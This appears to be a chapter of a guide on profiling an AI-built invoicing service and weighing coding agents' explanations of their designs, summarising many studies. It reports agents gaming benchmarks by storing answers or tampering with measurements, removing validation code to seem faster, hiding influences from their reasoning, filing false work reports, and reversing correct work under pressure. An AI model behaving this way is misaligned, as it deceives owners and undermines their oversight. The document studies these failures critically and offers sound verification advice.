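Before recording a profile, the owner writes down how much work each important operation should do and how long it should take, because almost any profile looks reasonable without an expectation to compare it with. A page that lists 50 invoices might need two database queries, no calls to other companies' services, and less than 200 milliseconds. Its response time should grow no faster than the number of invoices shown. The owner can work this out from what the page has to do, without reading the code.

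The next step is to choose a workload, meaning the data and requests the program will handle during the measurement. It should resemble real use, including unusual cases. If most customers have 20 invoices but one has 10,000, the test data should include a customer like that. Several people should also use the service at once, because locks cause delays only when requests overlap.

An agent can write the workload, but the owner should check that it exercises the slow code. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, expert fixes known to make programs faster and had it write workloads to show the improvement. In 47% of those workloads, the fix produced no significant speedup. Newer models may do better, but a bad design will look fast if the workload misses the slow code.

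The program then needs time to warm up. The first requests are often slow because the program is loading code, opening connections and filling caches. In languages such as Java, it is also compiling the busiest functions. Zhang and colleagues ran each system for 90 seconds before measuring, but no fixed time is right for every program. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 586 Java benchmarks, many of which did not settle within the warm-up their developers had chosen. It is safer to keep running the program until successive measurements stop falling. If customers will often use a freshly started server, the owner should measure the slow start separately.

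When comparing two versions, the owner should run both several times on the same machine, in random order, because measurements in the cloud can vary a great deal. In one study that Qi and colleagues cite, developers could detect a 10% slowdown only when they tested this way. *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran each test 20 times on the old and new versions and removed outliers. To measure the gain conservatively, it then reduced all the old times by 1%, then by 2%, and so on, until the new version was no longer significantly faster. It counted the last reduction before that point as the gain.

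The owner compares the results with the written expectations and explains each surprise, including the pleasant ones. If the owner expected a permission check for each of 50 invoices and the service ran only one, it may have checked them all together or left 49 unchecked. The owner should then test each explanation with another measurement. If a page is slow because it keeps reloading exchange rates, loading them once should remove most of the delay. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

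Finally, the owner repeats the measurement with two and four times as much data, because the function that takes the most time can change as the data grows. An operation that takes 5% of the time for 100 customers can take nearly all of it for 10,000.

### A listing whose time grows with the square

In the invoicing service, a page that lists customers with their outstanding balances takes 40 milliseconds for 100 customers, 160 for 200 and 640 for 400. All three times would probably pass unnoticed in ordinary use. But each doubling of the customers multiplies the time by four, so the time grows with the square of the input:

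time = 0.004 milliseconds × (number of customers)²

If this continues, 2,000 customers will take 16 seconds and 10,000 will take 400 seconds. The profile points to `find_balance`. Reading that function shows that it goes through every balance in the list for each customer, so 400 customers require 160,000 comparisons. An agent can fix this by building a table for looking up each balance directly by customer number, which takes about 400 steps to build and another 400 to use.

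Real timings are rarely this tidy because part of the time doesn't depend on the number of customers. The last column of this table adds 50 milliseconds for loading the page.

| Customers | Time if proportional (ms) | Measured time (ms) | Measured time plus 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| 200 | 80 | 160 | 210 |
| 400 | 160 | 640 | 690 |

The owner can remove the effect of the fixed overhead by comparing the increases between the times in the last column, which are 120 and 480 milliseconds. The second increase is four times the first, as one would expect from growth with the square. With proportional growth, it would be only twice the first. The times themselves grow by factors of 2.3 and 3.3, which could suggest a milder problem because they include the fixed overhead.

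Qi and colleagues describe the same kind of fault in a real project, the scheduling program Cal.com. A function took about six seconds to handle hundreds of date ranges because it ran one loop inside another. The coding agent Devin replaced the inner loop with a faster lookup and reported that the function then took about 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change about an hour after Devin submitted it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

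### One query for every row

Another page lists invoices with each customer's name. The owner expected two database queries, but a count shows 11 queries for 10 invoices, 51 for 50 and 201 for 200. The program fetches the list with one query and then runs another for each invoice to get the customer's name. Programmers call this the N+1 problem.

*Cobra* (2018) explains how simple-looking code can send a separate database query for every row. Many programs use an object-relational mapper, a library that lets them treat database rows as ordinary objects. A line such as `invoice.customer` looks as if it reads something already in memory, but the library may send a query to fetch it. The usual fix is a join, a single query that returns the invoices together with their customers.

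Timing the page at several sizes might not expose this fault. If each query takes 2 milliseconds, the queries take 22 milliseconds for 10 invoices, 102 for 50 and 402 for 200. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of invoices, as the owner expected. Most of that time is spent waiting, so a CPU profile would also show little. Only the number of queries clearly differs from what the owner expected.

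Poor test data can make even the query count look normal. The library keeps each row it has fetched, so if all 50 test invoices belong to one customer, it needs only two queries. The owner expects two, so they would not discover the fault until real customers arrived.

### What a profile shows about architecture

The call stacks and traces from a realistic workload show which parts of the service use one another. If an agent's diagram shows every refund passing through a single payments module, but some refund stacks go straight from a web page to the payment provider, the running service doesn't match the diagram. The owner can also look for repeated work, such as three modules that each load the same customer during one request. Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 performance problems that agents had fixed in public projects and found that repeated computation and redundant data processing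 caused 44% of them. Most of the 1,262 problems were probably in code that people wrote.

A profile can also show layers that do no useful work. A request might pass through a "manager", a "handler" and a "provider", each of which only calls the next. If these are ordinary functions, they take almost no time and appear only as a tall, narrow stack. If they are separate services, each adds a trip across the network. In one of their systems, Zhang and colleagues split a bank transfer among four services, which added four network calls and raised the average response time from 9.22 to 13.81 milliseconds. An agent merged the extra services back into one, and the time fell to 9.04 milliseconds.

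Unexpected network calls deserve particular attention. A trace might show that opening an invoice sends a request to an outside currency service. That would explain why the page sometimes takes three seconds, and mean that customers can't open invoices properly when that service is down. The owner may also want to know what information the request contains.

Zhang and colleagues made 65 slow systems and asked three experienced engineers to check them. The engineers identified the design fault from the system's behavior alone in 81.5% of cases. This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen faults that slow a system measurably. A design that duplicates tax rules in 40 places may be just as bad and still run quickly.

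A profile is better evidence that a part is used than that it is unused. A sampling profiler can miss a function that takes very little time, and compilers sometimes copy a small function into its caller, so it no longer appears separately. Other code runs only at the end of the year or when a payment fails. Before deleting a layer that seems unused, the owner should count calls over a longer period and search the source for other uses.

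A profile also can't show that an answer is right, since tax at the wrong rate takes just as long to calculate. Removing a permission check may look like an improvement, because security can make a system slower. When asked to make a system faster, some of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested removed logging or validation code. A profile also gives little indication of how easy the system is to change. To find out, the owner has to read the code, or make a small change and see how many files it affects.

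Developers can also find performance faults by reading code. Qi and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which developers found such faults far more often by reading code than by profiling. Part of the reason may be that they rarely profiled, but someone who notices two nested loops over all customers can spot the problem before a page becomes slow.

### How efficient agents' code is

Much of the evidence on new code comes from short programming problems. In *PerfArena* (2026), 12 models passed more than 90% of such problems, but the slowest model's correct solutions took on average 1.6 times as long to run as GPT-6 Astra's. Passing tests is therefore weak evidence of speed. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern when testing 16 models on data analysis. Kimi-K2.5 solved the fewest tasks of the leading models but had the highest efficiency score, 73.6%, on the tasks it solved. The human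 reference solutions scored 86.6%.

An agent may write code that is faster than a typical programmer's but much slower than an expert's. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that most benchmarks compare a model's code with a fast human solution, and that the model's code is generally slower. Qi and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which GPT-4's solutions took 3.12 times as long as the reference solutions. They also cite a study in which models' solutions ran faster than most human submissions.

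Invoicing services are larger than these problems, and their slow parts are harder to find. Several benchmarks therefore test whether agents can make a whole project faster. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks from the history of 10 projects. In each task, an expert had already made the code substantially faster, and an agent succeeded only if its version passed the tests and reached at least 95% of the speed of the expert's version. The table shows the best results in the original papers on GSO and three similar benchmarks.

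| Benchmark | Tasks | What it measures | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 in 10 projects | Share of tasks in which the agent about matches the expert | Under 5% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 in 9 projects | Average reduction in running time (experts: 10.85%) | 2.26% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 in 9 projects | Speedup as a fraction of the expert's | 0.225 |
| MicroPerf-Bench | 65 in 7 systems | Share of a planted slowdown that the agent removes | 42.0% |

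The first two rows are out of date. The GSO figure comes from models of early 2025, and the only agent results shown for SWE-Perf used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same period. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25% on GSO, according to the benchmark's winter 2025 report. Claude Opus 4.7 has since scored 44.1% and GPT-5.5 has scored 40.2%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* listing. Current models may well do better.

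Some of these gains may not be real. GSO now has a second score that penalises cheating, because leading models sometimes stored answers or interfered with the measurement. Ma and colleagues saw agents write code that worked only for the shape of data in the test, and one agent's code returned a table unchanged when it should have transformed it. As with tests, the owner should confirm any speedup on a workload kept hidden from the agent, with different sizes and customers.

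The SWE-fficiency score also needs careful reading. If an expert makes a program 5 times as fast and an agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 1.2/5 = 0.24 on that task. The benchmark then takes the harmonic mean of the scores, an average that gives low values a lot of weight. An agent that scores 1.5 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the other half gets only about 0.19. This helps explain how Claude Opus 4.5 could beat the expert's speed on 43% of tasks but score only 0.225 overall, which was still the best result. It did very well on many tasks and badly on others, rather than usually achieving about a quarter of what the expert did.

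Agents seem to do badly mainly because they look in the wrong place. Ma and colleagues traced the experts' gains to individual functions and found that over 68% came from functions the agent never edited. Agents also tended to stop after the first noticeable improvement. In the MicroPerf-Bench study by Zhang and colleagues, the most common failure was a correct change that saved no time, at 48.7% of the attempts that scored zero.

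### What happens to agents' performance fixes

Benchmarks have a fixed way to measure speed, but in ordinary projects people often accept a claimed speedup without checking it. Only 11% of the 1,262 fixes that Qi and colleagues studied included a performance test or benchmark. When the researchers reran 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 delivered less than the agent had claimed, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

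All 30 also changed a test, so they were not a random sample, and the failure rate among merged fixes in general could be higher or lower. Rejected fixes did worse, and only 6 of 23 claims held up. But Qi and colleagues describe that check as a pilot with three runs, mostly on agent-built workloads.

People don't always measure their own fixes either. Qi and colleagues cite a comparison in which 63.6% of 83 performance pull requests from people mentioned some validation, compared with 45.7% of 324 from agents. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), whose pilot study had the same numbers of pull requests, warns that the two groups came from different sets of projects. The human pull requests came from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, and the agents' from projects with at least 100. More popular projects may demand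 better evidence.

### Giving the agent a profiler

If agents often look in the wrong place, a profile should help them, and so far it seems to. Deng and colleagues built a workflow that uses py-spy to record where a program spends its time. The workflow removes samples taken during setup, groups the rest by function, and has a model write a short summary for the coding agent. After the agent submits a change, the workflow runs the affected tests, records a new profile, and asks the agent to improve the code further, up to five times. It keeps the fastest correct version.

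With GPT-5.1, the new workflow matched the expert on 39.2% of GSO tasks, compared with 19.6% for OpenHands, a general-purpose agent using the same model. On 100 tasks from SWE-fficiency, the shares were 74% and 26%. The comparison doesn't isolate the profiler's effect, because the new workflow also ran more tests and kept the agent working after its first success. The numbers are also hard to compare across studies, since the Stanford listing gives GPT-5.1 only 15.1% on GSO.

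In the NumPy task, the first two rounds produced only shortcuts in Python. The updated profiles then led the agent to write a new routine in C, and the fourth version ran 5.87 times as fast as the original. The fifth was slightly slower, so the workflow discarded it.

Zhang and colleagues gave one agent a tool for running workloads, profiling and collecting traces. The agent scored 47.7 in a single run with the tool, well above its scores in three runs without it, which ranged from 37.9 to 40.2 and averaged 39.4. It did worse on two of the seven systems, perhaps because the extra data distracted the agent.

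One example shows how a measurement can change an agent's diagnosis of a design. An agent working on a hotel booking system scored 0, 0 and 75.3 in three attempts without the tool. In the two failed attempts, it read the code and blamed frequent small calls between services. With the tool, it measured 22.2 seconds for the path through a shared database and 10.8 milliseconds for the alternative. It then fixed both problems and scored 88.8.

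Requiring the agent to benchmark its own fix is a simpler approach that may also help. Qi and colleagues cite a study of 81 performance faults in .NET programs in which an agent's success rate rose from 3% to 20% with this requirement. The owner of the invoicing service can require the same and ask for the workload and raw timings along with the code.

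## What an agent's explanation of its design can show

A profile may show that the invoicing service reads the amount paid on each invoice from a stored total instead of adding up the payments each time, but it can't show why the agent built the service that way. When the owner asks, the agent replies, "I store the total because adding up the payments would be slow. Only `record_payment` changes it."

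The owner can ask whether this explanation is faithful, meaning that a concern for speed actually led the agent to its choice, and whether it is true of the code. The owner also needs to know whether the design is sound, meaning that it does what the service needs and will keep doing so as the service grows. A faithful explanation may be wrong about the code, and the design may be unsound even if the explanation is both faithful and true.

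### Faithful, true and sound

Suppose the agent did choose the stored total for speed, but the refund code also changes the total and subtracts a refund twice if the payment provider replies late. The explanation is faithful about the agent's reason, but its claim about `record_payment` is false. The design is unsound because two parts of the service update the same figure by different rules.

Suppose the agent copied the stored total from an older file and never considered speed. Its explanation is true, since adding up the payments would be slow and only `record_payment` changes the total, but it is unfaithful because speed was not the agent's reason. The design is still unsound, because a refund leaves the total unchanged, so the customer appears to have paid in full.

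The agent may also have copied the stored total, and the refund code may change it, in which case the explanation is neither faithful nor true. But the design is still sound if the database saves each payment or refund together with the new total and cancels both if either fails, because the total is then always right.

The owner can check whether the explanation is true by searching the source for every line that changes the total. They can judge whether the design is sound by comparing it with the requirements, then trying a refund and two simultaneous payments. It is much harder to check whether the explanation is faithful to what influenced the model, because the code doesn't record that. Faithfulness matters mainly for guessing what the agent did elsewhere. For example, if the agent copied the stored total from an old file, it may have copied other things from the same file.

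An agent can also reason openly and still choose badly. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider an option that meets a requirement, then settle for one that doesn't. One agent considered the right approach, applying new data only to the fields that had failed, but chose another because it wanted to keep an error that the task had not asked it to keep. Anyone reading the agent's reasoning could have seen this mistake.

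### Explanations written after the fact

If the owner asks about the stored total six months later, a new session of the agent usually won't have the original conversation. It will read the code and infer a plausible reason, as a new employee would. Its answer may still begin with "I chose", which makes it sound as if the agent remembers the decision.

Many teams keep architecture decision records, which are short documents that state a design choice, its circumstances and the alternatives. If the agent saved a record with the code, the record is at least evidence of what the agent wrote at the time. A record generated later from the finished code may look the same, so the owner should check the project's history to see when the record first appeared.

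Models can write good reasons for decisions they didn't make. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou and Shahin, 2025) compared five models' reasons for architecture decisions with those of human experts, using 100 problems from GitHub and Stack Overflow. The models gave between 63% and 72% of the experts' arguments. They also gave many arguments that the experts hadn't mentioned, and the researchers considered about two-thirds of these helpful and 2% to 3% potentially misleading. Such reasons can be useful to an owner, but a model's ability to write them doesn't show that it knows why someone made the choice.

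Some models will even defend the opposite of what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 15 models to pick the better of two texts and give a reason, then calmly told each model that it had picked the other text and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the models gave only their choice, acceptance rose significantly in four of them. For DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

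Six models almost always noticed the switch with or without the earlier reasons, so not all models have this weakness. But some models seem to have noticed it mainly by rereading what they had written, and a new session that explains old code has no such text to reread. When Wu secretly switched the chosen text for 50 human participants, they noticed only 9% of the switches, and many then justified a choice they hadn't made.

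### Whether the stated reason is the real one

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know what influenced the model, so they usually plant an influence themselves. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added cues to their questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the cues in their explanations.

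Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 on reasoning models, which work through a problem in a written chain of thought before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that followed a hint acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as summarized in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains of thought were longer when models followed a hint without acknowledging it than when they acknowledged it, so an owner can't take a long, detailed account as a sign of honesty.

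Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. When a hint influenced an answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time, the highest. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, at 35.5%. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

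An owner often sees only the agent's final answer, which may leave out relevant information that the agent wrote in its chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the chain of thought with the answer in 10,506 cases where models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, only the chain of thought contained words related to the hint, while in 0.5% only the answer did. The share with such words only in the chain of thought ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Searching for words such as "professor" or "pattern" is a crude method, since a model can use them without admitting any influence. Nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the answer, either.

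Most of what influences a coding agent reaches it through tools, for example when it opens a file. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how often models disclose the influence. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer followed the preference, every model's chain of thought was less likely to state the decision to do so if the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes, and warning them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure.

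The questions were about matters of opinion, so the results may not apply to software. If they do, an agent that copies a design from an existing file may be especially unlikely to mention that it did so.

An explanation of a design often includes a reason for rejecting an alternative, such as "I didn't use a queue because the service has no way to retry failed jobs." *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested such reasons with small open models. Each model answered a question by choosing among several candidates with short profiles, then named one it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked. For about 32% of the specific reasons, the profile contained the fact the model had said was missing.

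When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. If its absence had mattered, adding it should have changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence. That happened clearly in only one of three groups of tests. So the stated reasons may have affected the choice, but the evidence is mixed.

Newer models' reasoning may not be easier to check. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

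### How often an agent's reasoning is wrong about the code

An owner can check many of an agent's claims without knowing what influenced the agent. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked such claims after running an agent with four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The patches passed the tests in 212 of the 400 runs and failed in 188.

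A language model then read the chain of thought from every run and listed each claim about the task that evidence could confirm or refute. For example, it would list the claim that a function returns a whole number, but not a plan to edit the function. The list had 76,537 claims, or 191 per run, though they made up less than a fifth of the text. An AI agent compared each claim with the task description, the original code and the libraries' documentation, and refuted 11.2% of them.

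The researchers checked 896 of the refuted claims and agreed that 773 were wrong. Adjusting for this gives an error rate of 9.6%. They didn't look for wrong claims that the AI had accepted, so the true rate is probably higher. The unadjusted error rates for the main kinds of claim were as follows.

| What the claim was about | Share that the AI refuted |
|---|---|
| What the task required | 5.5% |
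| How the existing code behaved | 13.5% |
| What a proposed mechanism would achieve | 14.7% |

The models could usually read the requirements in the task description, but they had to infer what the code did from the parts they had opened and predict how a mechanism would behave before its code was written. An explanation of a design consists largely of claims about how code behaves and what a mechanism achieves, which are less reliable than claims about requirements.

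In only 11.3% of the confirmed errors, the agent referred to something nonexistent or to the wrong thing. In more than half, it misstated what a real part of the code does or has to do. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a function to check the settings for Redis, a data store, and claimed that the program would call it while loading its configuration. The program called such functions only for the top-level sections of the configuration, so the new one never ran. A reader who searched for the function would have found it and might have believed the claim.

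Faulty claims were nearly as common in successful runs as in failed ones. They appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, and the two runs with the most faulty claims, 128 each, both succeeded. Sometimes the agent discovered its error before relying on it, and sometimes the patch didn't depend on the claim. Of the 400 runs, 391 contained a faulty claim and 186 of those failed, so learning that a run contains one would raise the estimated chance of failure only from 47.0% to 47.6%.

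Particular faulty claims mattered much more. The researchers traced about two-thirds (127) of the 188 wrong patches to at least one faulty claim. They found 182 claims that led to wrong patches, only about one in 26 of the faulty claims in the failed runs. A third of the 182 were about requirements, even though the models made fewer mistakes about requirements than about the code.

To test these links, they replayed each run to just before the agent submitted its patch and sent it a message correcting one claim. In 89.0% of these replays, the agent fixed the linked defect, usually with a small edit. Only 11.5% of the corrections made the whole patch pass, because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the fixed behavior.

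This is good evidence that correcting a specific false belief helps an agent repair its work, but weaker evidence that the belief caused the original mistake. The researchers already knew where the defect was, so their correction may have helped by pointing the agent to it, as a bug report would. Each link between a false belief and a mistake also depended on one researcher's judgment. Some patches may also have failed because of bad tests like those OpenAI's audit found in SWE-bench Pro.

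The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models made more false claims than their predecessors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved more tasks than DeepSeek-V3.2 and had a lower error rate, but it made twice as many claims and so made 60% more false ones. The newer Qwen model made 130% more false claims than its predecessor. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer models may reason more deeply and therefore take on harder questions.

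In 61 failed runs, the researchers found no faulty claim behind the defects. One agent correctly listed a function it had to move to another file, but then deleted the function from the old file and never added it to the new one. Checking the agent's reasoning wouldn't have found that mistake.

The study covered chains of thought, not justifications that agents give to users. It also excluded claims about the agent's own edits, because their truth depends on what the agent had changed. The claim that only `record_payment` changes the stored total is such a claim, so 9.6% isn't an estimate of how often the owner's agent is wrong. The rate in answers to users could be lower, because the agent has seen the finished code and leaves out passing guesses, or higher, because an answer may combine many details into one broad claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*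 (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports that agents wrote about their work.

### When the owner objects

If an owner tells the agent that storing the total was a mistake, the agent may reply, "You're right, I should have added up the payments." That reply is weak evidence of a bad design, because models often reverse their answers when challenged, whether or not the answers were right. In Wu's experiment, 13 models also faced open pressure to reverse their choice between two texts, and the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

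Coding agents can damage correct work when it is falsely blamed for a problem. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks. In each run, the researchers first confirmed that the work was correct, then sent a message or planted other information that blamed it for a later problem. The project contained evidence that supported the work, but the agent couldn't reach the information needed to settle the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

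The worst model damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. In one example, a manager blamed a valid security certificate for connection errors. The agent saw that it had no replacement and that removing the certificate would switch off secure connections, but removed the certificate anyway. Stronger models often did damage after finding evidence that supported the existing work, so an agent may defend its design well and then abandon it. Other replies were firmer, such as Claude Sonnet 5's answer to one repeated accusation, "Holding. No new facts since round one."

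The researchers deliberately used accusations that the agent couldn't check. In the invoicing service, the agent could often settle an objection by running the code, so it might concede less often.

Agents also tend to comply when an owner merely asks for improvements. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes agents repeatedly asked to reorganise code that was already sound. No model declined at first, and even the model that edited least made changes totalling about eight times the size of the original code before it stopped. If the owner asks how to improve the stored total, the agent will probably suggest something, so a suggestion isn't a sign that the design needs improving.

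An agent may be right to change its mind after an objection, because the owner may have pointed out a real fault. A record of what the agent thought before the objection lets the owner see whether it changed its mind because of new evidence. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents wrote down their claims, evidence and confidence before they read the user's reply, and this reduced changes made only to please the user.

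### How explanations affect the people who read them

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's advice whether or not the advice was right. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a similar finding for incorrect explanations. An agent's explanation can therefore make an owner more confident in a design without making them better at judging whether it is sound.

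The risk is probably greatest when the owner knows little about the subject. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports interviews with 20 developers about how they use AI. Fifteen said they asked AI for explanations before delegating unfamiliar work, while only six said they consulted documentation or other references. Someone who learns how payment systems work from the same model that built theirs may pick up its mistakes and fail to recognise them in the code.

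But explanations can also help developers judge code. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) tested AutoSD, a tool that forms hypotheses about a bug, tests them by running the program, and includes the results in its explanation. Developers judged proposed fixes more accurately with these explanations than without them on five of the six real bugs, and took about the same time. They also became better at judging two incorrect fixes, so they weren't just accepting any fix that came with an explanation.

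Six bugs are too few to measure the benefit. But AutoSD's explanations included results from running the program, so the developers could judge more than the argument. An agent that defends its architecture from memory provides no such results. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could question the agent but still missed most of the hidden defects.

Chains of thought are difficult to use for another reason. Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026), in *Useful but Unwieldy*, describe messages that are too long, too technical for the reader, or written as if the agent were talking to itself. At an average of about 25,000 tokens per run in the study by Wang and colleagues, an owner could easily spend longer reading the reasoning than the code. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

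### How much a convincing explanation should count

How much a convincing explanation should change the owner's opinion of a design depends on how much more often agents give one for sound designs than for unsound ones. If the two rates are close, the explanation should change the owner's opinion very little.

Suppose that before questioning the agent, the owner believes there is a 70% chance that the design is sound. Suppose also that the agent can convincingly defend 95% of sound designs and 80% of unsound ones. The second rate might be high because an agent that overlooked a problem when designing the service may overlook it again when defending the design.

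Imagine 1,000 such services. The design is sound in 700 of them, and 665 of these get a convincing defence. Of the 300 with an unsound design, 240 also get one. After hearing a convincing defence, the owner's belief in soundness should be

665 / (665 + 240) = 73%.

The defence raises the owner's belief that the design is sound by only about three percentage points. A poor defence would be more informative. The agent would give one for 35 of the sound designs and 60 of the unsound ones, so the owner's belief would fall to 35/95, or 37%.

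Now suppose the owner turns the explanation into a prediction that they can check. If the stored total is sound, it should still match the sum of the payments after 1,000 random payments, refunds and retries. Assume that this kind of prediction holds for 90% of sound designs and 30% of unsound ones. It would then hold for 630 of the 700 sound designs and 90 of the 300 unsound ones, so belief rises to

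630 / (630 + 90) = 88%.

If the prediction fails, belief falls to 70/280, or 25%. It stays above zero because the test may be wrong or a good design may have a small bug.

The test is useful because an unsound design would probably fail it. If the owner instead predicts that the invoice page will open, the prediction might hold for 90% of sound designs and 80% of unsound ones. Confirming it would raise the owner's belief that the design is sound only to 72%, slightly less than the agent's defence did. The owner can learn more from a prediction that is likely to be false if the design is unsound.

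The value of the explanation also depends on who hears it. An experienced architect might find only 40% of the defences of unsound designs convincing. If the architect still found 95% of the defences of sound designs convincing, a convincing defence would raise their confidence that a design is sound from 70% to 85%. The weak result of 73% therefore depends on assumptions about the listener as well as the agent. Most owners probably can't tell how well they judge these defences without testing themselves on designs known to be bad.

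An agent withdrawing its design when the owner objects is weak evidence that the design is unsound, just as a convincing defence is weak evidence that it is sound, because either can happen almost as often with sound designs as with unsound ones. If an agent withdraws 80% of sound designs and 90% of unsound ones when the owner objects, an owner who was 70% confident that a design was sound should still be 67% confident after a withdrawal. Several convincing explanations from the same model add little to the evidence from one, as with repeated reviews by one model.

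No study seems to have measured how often sound and unsound architectures get convincing explanations, or whether better justifications come with better designs. Zhou and Shahin compared the models' reasons with experts' reasons but didn't track how well the designs worked.

The closest evidence comes from *RACE-Bench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents' reasoning with reference accounts of how developers had added the same features. The benchmark has 528 tasks from 12 projects. For patches that failed the tests, the agents' reasoning covered 35.7% less of the reference than for successful patches, and it contained 94.1% more elements that the reference didn't support. The content of an agent's reasoning therefore seems to be related to whether its patch passes the tests.

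An owner can't easily use this relationship, because it depends on comparing the reasoning with an account of a solution that developers had already accepted, which nobody has for a new service. An agent that reasons well about a different but equally good solution may also score poorly. Passing tests doesn't show that the design is sound either, since fast, correct code may still be hard to change later.

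### Why explanations are still worth having

An explanation can save the owner a lot of searching. Without one, they may not know that the service stores a total or that the total's accuracy depends on which functions change it. Once the agent has named `record_payment`, a text search for other code that changes the total may take only a few minutes. If the search finds a refund function that also changes it, the owner knows the explanation is false and has a good place to look for a defect.

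Explanations can also expose assumptions that are hard to see in the finished code. In one run from the study by Wang and colleagues, an agent had to stop ordinary users of a forum from adding certain reserved tags to their posts. It asked whether capital letters should matter and wrote, "Probably exact." But the forum converted every tag to lower case before saving it, so an ordinary user could get the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`. Someone who noticed the word "probably" could have tested the assumption in a minute. Another agent left a fault in its code because "tests won't check", which is an even clearer reason to inspect the code.

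The details of an explanation can be more useful than its conclusion. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, AI reviewers rejected 27 patches that the study counted as correct. In 24 of these cases, the reviewers had pointed out a real defect, and in 18 of those the official fix had the same defect. Counting only the verdicts would make all 27 rejections look like mistakes.

A broad claim is easier to refute when the owner breaks it into smaller ones. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (2026) gives the example of a program that explains its findings and must not use speculative or accusatory language. One smaller claim lists every phrase the program can output, and another states that none of those phrases is speculative or accusatory. A reader can check the list against the code and then read the phrases, which is much easier than deciding whether the program is "careful".

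Software can do some of the checking. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) turns explanations of bugs into property-based tests. These tests rejected 105 of 245 incorrect patches from another agent (43%), so a patch that passes may still be wrong. But unlike a persuasive written explanation, a failed test gives the owner a specific input to investigate.

Another approach is to have a model explain what a change is for without showing it the original request. In *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a patch and part of the record of how the agent made it, and had the model infer which problem the patch was meant to solve. Their system then compared the inferred problem with the real one and asked the agent to revise the patch if they differed.

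On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-mini solved 63.2% of the tasks with this system and 56.2% without it. MiniMax-2.5 solved 79.4% with it and 75.8% without it. The gain didn't come from the comparison alone, because the system also reconstructed the agent's reasoning and gave it specific advice on what to revise. Asking the agent to criticise and revise its own work helped less, with a similar amount of extra computing.

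The owner could give a new session only the code that changes the stored total and ask what rule the code follows. If the answer is that the total increases with every payment and never decreases, the owner can see that refunds are missing. This check doesn't require knowing why the first agent wrote the code that way.

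## Questioning an agent about its architecture

An agent's defence of its design is weak evidence that the design is sound, but the details can show the owner of the invoicing service where to look. The owner should therefore ask questions whose answers they can check, such as which function enforces a particular rule.

It helps to form an opinion before asking the agent. Spatie's *Locally great, globally drifting* describes a developer's review of the front end of a customer-support product, all of which AI had written. The developer spent the first few hours without AI, looking through the folders, reading a few files and deciding where they would have put things, because they feared they would otherwise just agree with whatever answer the model gave. The owner of the invoicing service can sketch its parts on paper, with an arrow wherever one part needs another, and later compare the agent's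 map with the sketch.

### Five questions and their answers

These invented answers show the difference between a claim the owner can check and one that would fit almost any software.

| Question | Useful answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
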